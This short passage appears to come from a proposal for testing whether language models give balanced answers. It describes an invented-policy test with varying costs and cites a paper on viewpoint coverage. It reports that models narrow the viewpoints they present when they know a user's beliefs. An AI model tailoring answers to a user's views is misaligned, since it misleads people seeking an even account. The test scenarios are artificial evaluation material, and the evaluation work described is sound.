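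Researchers could test for balance without false balance by giving models a briefing on an invented policy with known effects. In one version, the policy would bring $40 million a year in benefits and $30 million in costs. In others, the costs would be $5 million or $100 million. They would check whether the answer reports both effects accurately and whether its assessment changes with the costs. A model would fail if its answers described the two sides as evenly matched in every version, or if they always mentioned the costs but dismissed them.

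Some test prompts should reveal which side the user is on. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints when they have information about the user's beliefs, so a test that leaves out those beliefs could make a model look more balanced than it is in ordinary conversations.
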